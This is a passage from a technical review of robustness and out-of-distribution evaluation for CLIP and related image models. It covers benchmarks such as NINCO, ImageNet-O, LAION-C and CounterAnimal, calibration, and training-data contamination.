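Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") by inspecting every candidate image themselves, and kept 5,879 images in 64 classes. They displayed a classifier's top five predictions beside each image to help them remember ImageNet's 1,000 classes. NINCO's labels are probably more reliable than ImageNet-OOD's, since the final check of ImageNet-OOD took six hours, or about a second per image. More than half of NINCO's classes are species, while ImageNet-OOD leaves out all living things because WordNet's categories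 for them overlap so much.

NINCO is hard because many of its classes closely resemble a class on the list. The best detector in the study, built on a Vision Transformer trained on ImageNet-21K, accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, usually as sea lions, and 84% of the donuts, usually as bagels. Zero-shot CLIP did worse on NINCO than ImageNet classifiers did, but it performed well on a set of simple artificial images, such as plain black or white ones. Some of the detectors that were best on photographs failed on these images.

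Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection*, built three more tests because scores on the usual sets had become too high to separate methods. Their ImageNet-X puts half of ImageNet's classes on the list and leaves out the other half, splitting up close relatives. Dalmatians are listed, for example, and Great Pyrenees dogs aren't. (Tu and colleagues' shape and texture results used an unrelated dataset with the same name.)

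ImageNet-FS-X adds images from ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-C, split by the same label list. The detector should accept a drawing of a dalmatian and flag a drawing of a Great Pyrenees. Both groups contain drawings, so flagging everything that isn't a photograph no longer works. Wilds-FS-X does the same with iWildCam animal images from new camera locations and fMoW satellite images from later years.

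The table gives AUROC for five of the nine CLIP-based methods in the study. NegLabel and CLIPN-A use extra labels or prompts intended to match images of unlisted classes. NegPrompt learns such prompts from 16 images per listed class, while CoOp learns only an ordinary prompt.

| Method | Usual sets | Hard sets | ImageNet-X | ImageNet-FS-X | iWildCam | fMoW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 90.5% | 63.7% | 74.3% | 68.8% | 76.4% | 52.8% |
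| NegLabel | 94.8% | 70.4% | 72.2% | 68.5% | 78.7% | 53.7% |
| CLIPN-A | 93.8% | 82.5% | 77.1% | 69.8% | 61.6% | 55.9% |
| CoOp | 92.4% | 67.5% | 76.6% | 69.4% | 71.4% | 56.4% |
| NegPrompt | 92.7% | 76.9% | 81.0% | 75.1% | 57.6% | 56.3% |

"Usual sets" combines iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O. "Hard sets" combines NINCO and SSB-hard. Bitterwolf and colleagues found classes the model was asked about in 41.6% of SSB-hard images, so part of the low scores on "Hard sets" may come from wrong labels.

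NegLabel beats MCM by more than four points on the usual sets but does worse than MCM on ImageNet-X. All nine methods do worse on ImageNet-FS-X than on ImageNet-X, though their ranking hardly changes (rank correlation 0.90). On fMoW, no method gets far above the 50% expected from random scores. Zero-shot CLIP correctly classifies only about a fifth of the images from fMoW's listed classes, so its outputs provide little basis for detecting images that fit none of them.

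Better classification doesn't guarantee better detection. On iWildCam images from familiar camera locations, CoOp raised accuracy from 7.6% to 40.8%, but its AUROC for the whole test was five points below MCM's. The unlisted images in that test include photographs with no animal, which may be easier to flag than those of an unlisted species.

Newer sets are coming into use alongside the older ones. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), for example, lists NINCO and ImageNet-OOD among its test sets, as well as the older ImageNet-O.

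### Unlisted does not mean unknown

Whether an image counts as OOD in these tests depends only on the label list. CLIP has surely seen many captioned photographs of donuts, but donuts are OOD on NINCO because ImageNet has no donut class. A good detection score therefore doesn't show that CLIP can notice something it has never encountered.

Some methods depend on this prior knowledge. For example, adding extra labels to catch images of unlisted classes works only if CLIP can connect those labels with what the images show. This is a reasonable use of CLIP, but it may help much less with objects that are rare on the web.

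It isn't clear how much having seen a class in training helps. Hendrycks and colleagues warned that ImageNet-O would become trivial for models trained on the larger ImageNet collection, which contains ImageNet-O's images. Bitterwolf and colleagues later found that training on ImageNet-21K did not help substantially more with the NINCO classes it contains than with the others, so the benefit seems to come from better visual features in general.

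### What an accuracy on ImageNet-O means

Hendrycks and colleagues, who also made ImageNet-A, created ImageNet-O in 2019. They started with images from outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes, kept those that a ResNet-50 confidently assigned to one of those classes, and then picked 2,000 clear images by hand. The label list has 200 ImageNet classes, including triceratops, and one of the images shows a *T. rex*, which is not an ImageNet class.

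No label on the list should be correct for these images, so Hendrycks and colleagues use the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) instead of accuracy. AUPR is high when a model is less confident about ImageNet-O's images than about ordinary images of the 200 classes.

Some papers report an accuracy on these images anyway. In *CLIMP*, Shabtay, Zimerman and colleagues (2026) replaced CLIP's Transformers with Mamba, a type of network that needs less memory for large images and long texts. They report a "top-1 accuracy" of 49.8% on ImageNet-O and 27.0% on ImageNet-Sketch for one version of their model. They treat both as measures of robustness and highlight the ImageNet-O result because a CLIP model trained on 167 times as much data scored 42.3%.

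The two percentages aren't comparable. On ImageNet-Sketch, a correct answer names the object in the drawing. The ImageNet-O class list on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, contains only 200 ImageNet classes, and the images aren't supposed to show any of them. Each image's label is most likely the class ResNet-50 mistook it for. If so, CLIMP's 49.8% means it made the same mistake as ResNet-50 about half the time.

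That isn't necessarily bad, since "triceratops" may be the closest available answer for a *T. rex*, and Bitterwolf and colleagues found that about 20% of ImageNet-O's images do show a listed class. But a model gets no credit for being unsure, and the dataset was designed to test whether models are unsure about such images.

Other results also suggest that this accuracy doesn't measure robustness. CLIMP gets 43.5% on ImageNet itself. Tu and colleagues report that a ViT-B/16 CLIP model trained on LAION-2B, the type CLIMP beat on ImageNet-O, averages 64% over ImageNet and six shifted test sets. It would be odd for a much weaker classifier to be more robust on only one of these datasets. CLIMP's image encoder started from ImageNet training, as ResNet-50 did, so the two may make more of the same mistakes. This can't be the whole explanation, because Transformer models that also started from ImageNet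 training scored between 28% and 40%.

ImageNet-O also accounts for most of CLIMP's lead in average robustness. The better version of CLIMP beats the best Transformer by an average of 2.0 points over five datasets, but by only about 0.5 points without ImageNet-O, the one dataset that has no correct labels.

### Detection across many CLIP models

Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)*, compared 51 zero-shot CLIP models with 32 fine-tuned ones and many other ImageNet models. Their extended study covered more CLIP models and added NINCO as a test set. Among zero-shot CLIP models with the same source of training data, those with higher ImageNet accuracy were also better at detection. On three of the five original test sets, models trained on OpenAI's data did better than models of equal accuracy trained on LAION.

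The table gives results from the extended study for six ViT-L/14 models. Accuracy is averaged over ImageNet and six shifted test sets, and the detection scores over NINCO, ImageNet-O and the four usual sets. The last column shows calibration error (explained below) before and after a correction called temperature scaling.

| Training data | Accuracy | AUROC | FPR95 | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
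| LAION-400M | 68% | 86% | 59% | 17% → 6% |
| LAION-2B | 72% | 88% | 52% | 11% → 4% |
| MetaCLIP-400M, filtered | 76% | 89% | 50% | 9% → 6% |
| DFN-2B, filtered | 78% | 91% | 39% | 7% → 4% |
| CommonPool-XL | 72% | 87% | 54% | 3% → 4% |
| CommonPool-XL, filtered | 75% | 88% | 54% | 8% → 3% |

Careful filtering of the training data seems to matter at least as much as its quantity. The model trained on 400 million MetaCLIP pairs did slightly better at detection than the one trained on two billion LAION pairs. The averages include Places, Textures and ImageNet-O, so mislabeled images raise every model's FPR95 and may make the best models' lead look smaller than it is.

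Not all newer types of model improve on CLIP. SigLIP ViT-L/16 reached an AUROC of 91%, compared with 88% for OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14, but BLIP-2 reached only 66%. Prompts that improve classification can make detection slightly worse. For OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/16, using 80 prompt templates instead of one raised accuracy from 57% to 59% but also raised FPR95 from 55% to 57%.

Tu and colleagues describe zero-shot CLIP as competitive with other models at detection, while Bitterwolf and colleagues found that it wasn't competitive on NINCO. Differences in the detection methods used with the other models probably explain much of the disagreement. Tu and colleagues used only the simple softmax score for the ImageNet models. Bitterwolf and colleagues also tried methods that use a classifier's internal features, which produced the strongest results.

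### Whether CLIP's confidence can be trusted

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. To measure calibration error, researchers group predictions by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. If a model is 80% confident about 100 images and gets 70 right, the gap for that group is 10 percentage points.

A 2021 study, which mainly used models trained on OpenAI's data, found CLIP unusually well calibrated. But Tu and colleagues later found that CLIP models trained on an 80-million-pair subset of LAION were less well calibrated than standard ImageNet models.

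Much of this error is easy to correct with temperature scaling, which divides all of a model's class scores by one constant chosen on labeled images. This changes the model's confidence but not its answers. After Tu and colleagues chose the constant using half of ImageNet's validation images, zero-shot CLIP models were better calibrated than other models of similar accuracy. The improvement carried over to shifted test sets such as ImageNet-A, which didn't clearly happen for the other models. Some newer models are harder to correct. ViTamin-L, the most accurate model in one of the comparisons at 79%, still had a calibration error of 17% after scaling.

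The first study states that fine-tuning on ImageNet lowers calibration error, while the second states that fine-tuning raises it. The second is more likely to be right, because both studies describe a trade-off between accuracy and calibration, which would not exist if fine-tuning improved both.

Good calibration on listed classes doesn't solve the problem of detecting images of other classes. Tu and colleagues chose the temperature using only images whose correct class was on the list, so a corrected confidence of 90% may not be reliable for a photograph of something else.

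## Images distorted or chosen to mislead

Most of the test sets described so far use images that researchers found online or commissioned, so they may differ from ImageNet in several ways at once. In a controlled test, the experimenter decides what changes, for instance by blurring photographs by a set amount or by comparing photographs of one animal on two different backgrounds. This should make it easier to tell why accuracy drops, although some of these tests change more than their makers intended.

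### ImageNet-C

The best-known set of distorted images is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 "corruptions" to ImageNet's validation photographs at five severities each, which gives 75 versions of every photograph. The corruptions fall into four groups:

- Noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise, which resemble the effects of poor light or faulty data.
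- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness.
- Digital: changes in contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors by those of AlexNet:

CE(c) = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s, c)

Here E(s, c) is the model's error rate on corruption c at severity s. If a model averages a 40% error rate on foggy pictures and AlexNet averages 80%, the model's corruption error for fog is 50%. A ResNet-50's corruption error averaged 76.7% over all 15 corruptions, ranging from 57% for brightness to 89% for frosted glass. But when the team counted only the errors that the corruptions added, ResNets did no better than AlexNet, so their improvement came from higher accuracy in general rather than greater robustness.

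ImageNet-C applies the same distortions whatever the model, so it measures average performance, whereas adversarial attacks measure the worst case for a particular model.

Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged training on the corruptions because they wanted to know how models handle distortions they have never seen, as people easily do with a new photo filter. Developers of ImageNet classifiers could avoid training on the corruptions, but developers who train on web images can't easily do so. Li and colleagues easily found similar pictures in LAION-400M by searching for the names of the corruptions and related terms.

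Familiar distortions can still be hard for models to handle. Zero-shot CLIP scored 25.5% on ImageNet-C in the 2026 comparison by Huang and colleagues, while the stronger, fine-tuned models that Li and colleagues tested averaged about 60% or more. Much of the difference may come from severity, since studies of test-time adaptation often use only the harshest level. An ImageNet-C score is hard to interpret without knowing which severity levels it covers.

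Researchers still use classic distortions partly because they know how people perform on them. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026), for example, tested 31 models, including several CLIP models, on noise, altered contrast and other distortions for which human laboratory data already existed.

### LAION-C's six distortions

Li and colleagues designed LAION-C in 2025 to be out of distribution even for models trained on web images. They chose six distortions so artificial that similar images should be rare online, and applied each at five intensities.

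| Distortion | What happens to the photograph | Weakest to strongest |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Tiles from other photographs, matched by color, replace it | Tiles 4 to 28 pixels wide |
| Vertical lines | Short colored lines redraw it | 224 to 60 columns of lines |
| Glitched | Blocks slide sideways and the color channels separate | 4 to 20 blocks, with larger shifts |
| Luminance checkerboard | Squares in a 14-by-14 grid become lighter or darker | Brightness changes of 50 to as much as 255 |
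| Geometric shapes | Squares, circles and stars cover it | 150 to 1,000 shapes, hiding 62% to 93% of the object |
| Stickers | Small patches of other photographs cover it | 100 to 1,200 patches, hiding 66% to 92% of the object |

The photographs come from ImageNet's validation set. Li and colleagues grouped 285 of its classes into 16 broad ones, such as bird, boat, chair and tool, so that people could take the same test. The full set has 131,040 distorted images, made from 273 photographs per broad class. Random guessing gets 6.25% of them right. The team set the strongest intensity so that either people or a mid-sized Vision Transformer did no better than guessing.

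To check that the images were unfamiliar, the team used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares two sets of images by their vectors from an image encoder:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average vectors of the two sets, and Σ₁ and Σ₂ are their covariance matrices, which describe how the vectors spread around those averages. Two sets with the same average and covariance have an FID of 0. The FID was about 70 between LAION and LAION-C, and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C.

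The encoder was a CLIP model, so these distances measure how much the images differ in CLIP's representation. They don't rule out similar images in the training data. LAION probably contains some, because photo mosaics and "glitch art" are established styles, and Li and colleagues based their glitch effect on a publicly available program. Still, it's reasonable to conclude that LAION-C is further out of distribution than ImageNet-C for models trained on LAION.

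### Whether the test is solvable

Models also do worse on LAION-C than on a version of ImageNet-C with the same 16 classes, which Li and colleagues take as further evidence that LAION-C is unfamiliar to them. But a distortion can also make a picture hard by destroying the object. To rule this out, the team fine-tuned ViT-H/14, a large model with CLIP pre-training, on more than 336,000 other photographs with the same distortions. Its accuracy on mosaics rose from 45.2% to 80.6%, so most of the mosaics must still contain usable information.

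The table shows this experiment alongside results for people and for the best model on each distortion.

| Distortion | ViT-H/14 before | ViT-H/14 after | Average person | Best person | Best model without this training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% |
| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% |
| Glitched | 69.8% | 96.8% | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% |
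| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% |

The gains on shapes and stickers are less certain because a second table in the paper gives very different starting accuracies for them. In that table, the model correctly classified only 14% of the pictures with the strongest stickers, even after training. Those pictures may be impossible to classify and so add little to a benchmark.

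### How well LAION-C separates models

Li and colleagues evaluated 58 models, most of them trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet. The study's main CLIP models had also been fine-tuned on ImageNet, so their scores don't measure zero-shot CLIP's performance.

The paper reports that LAION-C separates models better than older tests do. For nine models pre-trained on LAION-2B, it gives a standard deviation of about 27% on LAION-C, compared with an average of about 10% on other OOD datasets. But the 27% figure covers all five intensities and probably includes the difference between easy and hard pictures. In the main results, the overall scores of four models pre-trained on LAION-2B have a standard deviation of only about 10 points.

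Models with similar ImageNet scores can still differ widely on LAION-C. The ViT-H/14 scored 88.6% on ImageNet and a smaller ViT-B/32 scored 85.4%, but on LAION-C they scored 57.3% and 36.4%. Model rankings on LAION-C are similar to those on ImageNet-C. Across 40 models, the two benchmarks put about 83% of pairs in the same order (Kendall's tau of 0.66).

### Models against people

Nineteen students classified 11,400 images in total in a darkened laboratory. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds, then had two seconds to click one of 16 icons. Their average score was 47.0% and the best human score was 55.2%, but since each person saw only two of the six distortions, the best score must combine different people's results. The best model, a large Vision Transformer called EVA, scored 67.5%. OpenAI's ViT-L/14, fine-tuned on ImageNet, scored 57.8%.

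EVA's lead comes mainly from the checkerboard, shapes and stickers. On mosaics, the best person beat every model. Li and colleagues suspect that models recognize heavily covered objects partly from the visible background, so a high score on stickers may reflect good guessing from context.

People and models also made mistakes on different images. The researchers measured this with error consistency:

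κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here p₀ is how often two observers are both right or both wrong, and pₑ is how often this would happen by chance. If a person and a model are each right 60% of the time, they should match on 52% of images by chance. If they match on 70%, κ is 0.38. Between people and models, κ was no higher than about 0.45, so equal accuracy doesn't mean that a model and a person get the same images right.

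How models compare with people also depends heavily on the distortion. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) laid semi-transparent geometric masks over photographs from ten ImageNet classes. Six people with no time limit averaged over 93% at every difficulty level, while most of the models tested often did much worse, even with the faintest mask. People could see the object through these masks, whereas the shapes in LAION-C hide most of it.

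### Do artificial distortions stand for real surprises?

Nobody can list in advance every strange image a model will be given, so Li and colleagues offer LAION-C as a proxy for unexpected input in general. This works only if robustness to one kind of unexpected input carries over to other kinds. Model rankings on LAION-C and ImageNet-C mostly agree, which is some evidence that it does.

Other evidence suggests that robustness to one kind of distortion transfers only to a limited extent. Zimmerli and colleagues trained ResNet-50 models on their masks and found that they could handle masks with new shapes but not new colors. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier work in which training on one type of blur didn't prepare a model for others. Taori and colleagues found that robustness to corruptions barely predicted robustness on the new photographs in ImageNetV2.

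The choice of distortions matters too. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) points out that ImageNet-C has three kinds of noise and four kinds of blur, but no hidden objects, shifts in position or rotations. LAION-C includes hidden objects, but not objects that are turned around or moved to unusual places.

LAION-C is therefore a good way to measure how quickly a model's accuracy falls as pictures become more distorted, and it may show whether the model depends on texture. It is much weaker evidence of how the model will handle a photograph from an unfamiliar country or an animal in an unusual setting.

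### Backgrounds chosen to mislead CLIP

CounterAnimal tests models on real photographs of animals in unusual settings. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, arguing that most existing tests target the weaknesses of ImageNet models. A spurious feature is something that often appears with a class but isn't part of it, such as snow in pictures of polar bears.

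The team downloaded 300 to 800 recent photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, discarded unclear ones and labeled the backgrounds by hand. They then ran a CLIP model, a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, on every photograph. If its accuracy on an animal varied by more than five percentage points between backgrounds, they put the photographs with the highest-accuracy background in an "easy" group and those with the lowest-accuracy background in a "hard" group. The final dataset has 45 animals, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones. The model recognized 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass.

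That model was bound to do much worse on the hard photographs, because its own mistakes determined the groups. But other CLIP models also did worse on them, and their accuracy often dropped more than that of ImageNet classifiers. Wang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet classifiers are more robust to the spurious features in CounterAnimal.

One objection is that choosing images to mislead one kind of model favors the other kind. ImageNet-A has the opposite bias to CounterAnimal because its makers filtered it with a ResNet-50. Wang and colleagues tested the objection by building a second version of CounterAnimal, CounterAnimal-I, using an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 to choose the backgrounds.

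| Model | Training data | Drop on CounterAnimal | Drop on CounterAnimal-I |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (chose CounterAnimal) | LAION-400M | 30.2 points | 19.7 points |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | OpenAI's data | 23.5 points | 19.8 points |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's data | 15.1 points | 14.1 points |
| ResNet-50 (chose CounterAnimal-I) | ImageNet | 15.4 points | 27.7 points |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 10.0 points | 18.4 points |
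| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 7.7 points | 12.7 points |

ImageNet classifiers look more robust than CLIP models on the first version and less robust on the second. Wang and colleagues expected this because each kind of model learns the coincidences in its own training data. Their result justifies using CounterAnimal to find CLIP's weaknesses, but neither version can show which kind of model is more robust overall.

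CounterAnimal is more useful for comparing CLIP models with one another. Among ViT-L/14 models, the drop was 17.6 points after training on LAION-400M and 16.0 points after training on the much larger LAION-2B. For models trained on DataComp-1B and DFN-2B, which were filtered more carefully, the drops were 9.4 and 10.2 points. Larger models also generally had smaller drops.

Zimmerli and colleagues found a similar pattern with masks, corruptions and drawings. Across 36 models of various kinds, they measured the share of correctly classified images that a model got wrong after a change to the image. This share was about 3 points lower for models with ten times more training data and about 13 points lower for models ten times larger. Larger models also tended to have more training data, so these figures don't fully separate the two effects.

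### How much of the drop comes from the background

In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) tested how much of the drop on CounterAnimal comes from backgrounds by cutting out each animal and placing it on plain gray. For CLIP ViT-L/14, the gap between easy and hard photographs shrank from 15.0 points to 8.5. More than half of the gap remained, so the hard photographs are probably harder for other reasons too. For example, the easy background for flamingos is water and the hard one is sky, and a flamingo against the sky is usually flying, which also changes its outline.

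Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, examined which parts of each photograph CLIP ViT-B/16 relied on when it made a mistake. They attributed only 6.2% of its errors on easy photographs and 7.3% on hard ones to the background. About 60% of the errors were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah. The background percentages may understate its influence, because the background could affect which of two similar cats the model chooses even when the model relies mainly on the animal.

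Agarwal and colleagues also built COVAR, which keeps the object and changes its surroundings. They used an image-editing model to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 settings, from beaches to kitchens. CLIP's accuracy fell by 23.8 points on average. Some classes showed almost no drop, while others fell by more than 50 points. Some of the decline may be due to flaws in the edited pictures.

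CLIP's accuracy also depends on the background in Waterbirds, an older test whose makers did not choose images because CLIP got them wrong. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that OpenAI's CLIP correctly classified 88.3% of waterbirds shown on water but only 70.1% of those shown on land. When Rubinstein and colleagues removed the backgrounds, a larger CLIP model's accuracy on its worst combination of bird and background rose from 83.6% to 96.0%.

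So CLIP does rely on backgrounds, but CounterAnimal's full drop overstates how much, because part of it comes from harder photographs. Later papers don't always separate the two effects. *SwordBench* (2026), for instance, presents the drop as evidence that CLIP bases its predictions partly on context.

### Misleading text and generated images

Text in a picture can mislead CLIP in much the same way as a background. On the web, the words on a package or a sign often name what the picture shows, so reading them is useful. Test sets for this problem put the wrong name on an object. RTA-100 contains 1,000 photographs in 100 categories, with a printed or handwritten label attached to the real object. ImageNet-typo digitally adds wrong class names to ImageNet photographs.

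The tests measure whether the object or the lettering determines CLIP's answer, as cue-conflict images do for shape and texture. Both can be familiar to CLIP. *From What to How* (2025) found that CLIP resisted misleading visual features better than linear classifiers, but was significantly worse at handling text in images and ambiguous class names. More detailed prompts helped, particularly with text.

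*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, April 2026) tests 22 vision-language models on ImageNet-A, both sets of misleading text, and a new set of 1,000 generated images showing ten kinds of animal. To make the new set, the team automatically searched for scene descriptions that would produce pictures a classifier gets wrong. These pictures show animals in odd situations, such as wearing clothes in fog.

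CLIP models classified only 38.25% of the generated animals correctly, which is poor for a ten-way choice. But the search kept pictures because they fooled a classifier, and it used CLIP to judge whether they matched the intended animal. As with CounterAnimal, the score is weak evidence of how often CLIP fails on ordinary pictures, or even on ordinary generated ones.

SigLIP 2 was the most robust family overall, and it also did best when the researchers adapted the image encoders to outline objects or answer questions about pictures. Heat maps suggested that CLIP's attention moved from the object to the added text, while SigLIP 2 used the text mainly when the object was unclear. Jia and colleagues suspect that SigLIP 2's training data explains its advantage, but its training method also differs from CLIP's, and the audit doesn't test data and method separately.

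### When adversarial training backfires

Six of the audited models were "robust" versions of CLIP, which their developers had fine-tuned to resist adversarial attacks. The audit found that these models were generally less robust than standard CLIP to natural difficulties, despite comparable ImageNet accuracy. They scored 34.2% on ImageNet-A and 31.6% on RTA-100.

Jia and colleagues conclude that protection against artificial changes doesn't carry over to natural ones and can make a model worse at handling them. But their audit compares families of models, and its standard CLIP group includes a ResNet as well as OpenAI's models. Comparing each robust model with the exact model it started from would show more clearly how much of the difference comes from adversarial training.

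Earlier studies of ordinary classifiers found a similar pattern. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) compared 89 models on images that lacked the usual cues, such as a typical background. Adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest effective robustness of any group. Taori and colleagues had found that adversarial training reduced ResNet-50's accuracy on difficult video frames. Anyone choosing a "robust" CLIP model should therefore check what it is robust to, and test it on natural images as well as on the attacks it was trained to resist.

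## Searching and changing the training data

CLIP may score well on a test set because it generalizes to unfamiliar images or because it was trained on similar ones. Researchers have tried to find out which by searching the pre-training data and by training new models on data they control.

Test images can overlap with pre-training data in two ways. **Sample contamination** means that the pre-training data contains copies or near-copies of the test images. **Domain contamination** means that it contains images in the same style, even if none of them is a copy. For example, a model trained on millions of drawings, but none from ImageNet-Sketch, has domain contamination without sample contamination. Researchers can search for copies fairly easily, but they have to remove a whole style from the data and train a new model to measure its effect.

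### Searching for copies

After training CLIP, OpenAI searched the training data for copies of images from 35 test datasets. Deleting copies before training would have been possible only for datasets it already planned to use. The team ran a duplicate detector, inspected the matches and chose a similarity cut-off for each dataset. It then put test images above the cut-off in an "overlap" group and the rest in a "clean" group.

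The team estimated the effect of copies by subtracting accuracy on the clean group from accuracy on the whole dataset. If r is the share of images in the overlap group, then

acc(all) − acc(clean) = r · [acc(overlap) − acc(clean)]

If the overlap r is small, the effect is small even if CLIP does much better on the copies. The median overlap was 2.2% and the average was 3.2%. Nine datasets had no detected overlap, including specialized ones such as MNIST, CLEVR and GTSRB, as well as ObjectNet, which is newer than CLIP's training data.

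The largest effect was on Birdsnap, where 12.1% of the images overlapped and accuracy on the full set was 0.6 points higher than on the clean group. By the formula, CLIP did about five points better on the overlapping images than on the others. Country211 had the largest overlap, 21.5%, because OpenAI built it from a photo collection that also supplied some of CLIP's training data. The effect there was only 0.2 points because the captions of the duplicated photos often left out the location, so seeing those photos in training didn't give CLIP the answer.

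These estimates are uncertain because the team couldn't check how many copies the detector missed among 400 million images, and because the overlap group may be easier or harder for reasons other than duplication. In Kinetics700, for example, many of the "copies" were plain black frames from video transitions, and CLIP's accuracy on the overlap group was about 20 points lower. CIFAR-100 images are so small that the detector confused different birds and planes.

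LAION-400M is public, so anyone can run a similar search on it. In a 2023 study, Mayilvahanan and colleagues counted the test images that had a near-copy in LAION-400M or in ImageNet's training set.

| Test set | Images | With a near-copy in ImageNet's training set | With a near-copy in LAION-400M |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 50,000 | 1,336 (2.7%) | 70 (0.1%) |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,889 | 18 (0.04%) | 1,553 (3.1%) |
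| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 104 (0.3%) | 297 (1.0%) |
| ImageNetV2 | 10,000 | 10 (0.1%) | 24 (0.2%) |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 10 (0.1%) | 5 (0.1%) |
| ObjectNet, shared classes | 18,574 | 0 | 0 |

The LAION-trained model in that study scored 34 points higher on copied sketches than on those without a close match. Even if copying caused the whole difference, it would add only about one point to the overall score, since 3.1% of the sketches have copies. Sample contamination is therefore a minor problem for these datasets. But a search for copies does not account for the millions of other drawings in LAION.

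### Training on different sources

*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tests five possible causes of CLIP's effective robustness: the size of the training set, the kind of images in it, the captions, the prompts used at test time and the contrastive loss. Earlier work had already ruled out size by showing that training on a random subset of the same data lowers a model's accuracy but doesn't change its effective robustness.

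To test the role of captions, the team needed images with both captions and class labels. They traced ImageNet's training images back to Flickr and recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of them. The text included the class name for 94% of these images. They then trained CLIP models on the images with their captions and ordinary classifiers on the same images with their labels.

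When the team plotted accuracy on the shifted test sets against ImageNet accuracy, both kinds of model fell on roughly the same line. Neither was nearly as robust as OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's trained text encoder made the new CLIP models more accurate, but no more robust for their level of accuracy.

The team also tried the reverse, keeping CLIP's usual kind of images and removing most of the language. They first trained a model on only the Flickr images in YFCC-15M, using SimCLR, a method that matches altered copies of the same picture. They then fine-tuned it as an ordinary classifier on the 1.7 million images whose title or description contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class.

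| Trained on YFCC-15M | ImageNet | Average of shifted test sets |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with full captions | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| SimCLR, then a classifier | 35.7% | 18.8% |

The classifier nearly matched CLIP without a language model and with labels for only 11% of the images. Those labels came from captions, so captions still helped to assemble the training set.

Prompts didn't explain CLIP's robustness either. The team tried over a hundred combinations of templates, class names and random words, and some raised effective robustness, but only because they lowered accuracy. Replacing some of CLIP's answers with random guesses had the same effect, since a model that guesses at random does equally badly on every test set. Several contrastive methods trained on ImageNet's images alone showed little or no effective robustness, which is evidence against the contrastive loss as the explanation.

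That leaves the kind of images in the training set as the main cause. These experiments are more informative than a search for copies because they change one factor at a time, but they don't show which images matter. YFCC might help because its photographs are more varied, or because some of them resemble the test images.

*Quality Not Quantity* (Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) extended the comparison to six sources of image-text pairs, each with 5 to 15 million examples. No source was best on every shifted test set.

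| Source | Where the pairs come from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YFCC | Flickr | Not the most robust on any of the three harder sets |
| LAION | Web pages | Among the best on ImageNet-R |
| CC-12M | Web pages | Among the best on ImageNet-R |
| RedCaps | Reddit | Most robust on ObjectNet |
| Shutterstock | A stock-image site | Best on ImageNet-Sketch, among the best on ImageNet-R |
| WIT | Wikipedia | Not the most robust on any of the three harder sets |

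All six sources gave nearly the same line on ImageNetV2, which fits the view that it is a mild shift. The other results suggest that each source helps with the test sets it resembles. RedCaps consists mostly of photographs that Reddit users posted, which may look more like ObjectNet's household pictures, while stock-image sites sell many illustrations. But the researchers didn't count the sketches in each source, so this explanation is only plausible.

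When Nguyen and colleagues trained CLIP on 7.5 million pairs from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION, its effective robustness was between the levels for each source alone. Using all 30 million pairs from the two sources gave the same result. As one source's share of the mix grew, effective robustness moved smoothly toward that source's level. Averaging the outputs of two models, each trained on one source, had much the same effect as mixing the data. A larger and more varied training set can therefore make CLIP less robust on a particular test set than the best single source would.

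### Removing the closest matches

A more direct test is to delete the training images that resemble a test set and train CLIP again. For this, Mayilvahanan and colleagues needed a measure of resemblance. They converted every image into a vector with a CLIP image encoder, f, and took the cosine similarity between each test image t and its nearest neighbor in a training set D:

s(t, D) = maxₓ cos(f(t), f(x)), where x ranges over the images in D

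By this measure, 97.5% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, 86.7% in ImageNet-R and 35.5% in ImageNetV2 had a closer match in LAION than in ImageNet's training set. These percentages are for LAION-200M, which the team made by removing duplicates and very similar images from LAION-400M so that repeated training would be practical.

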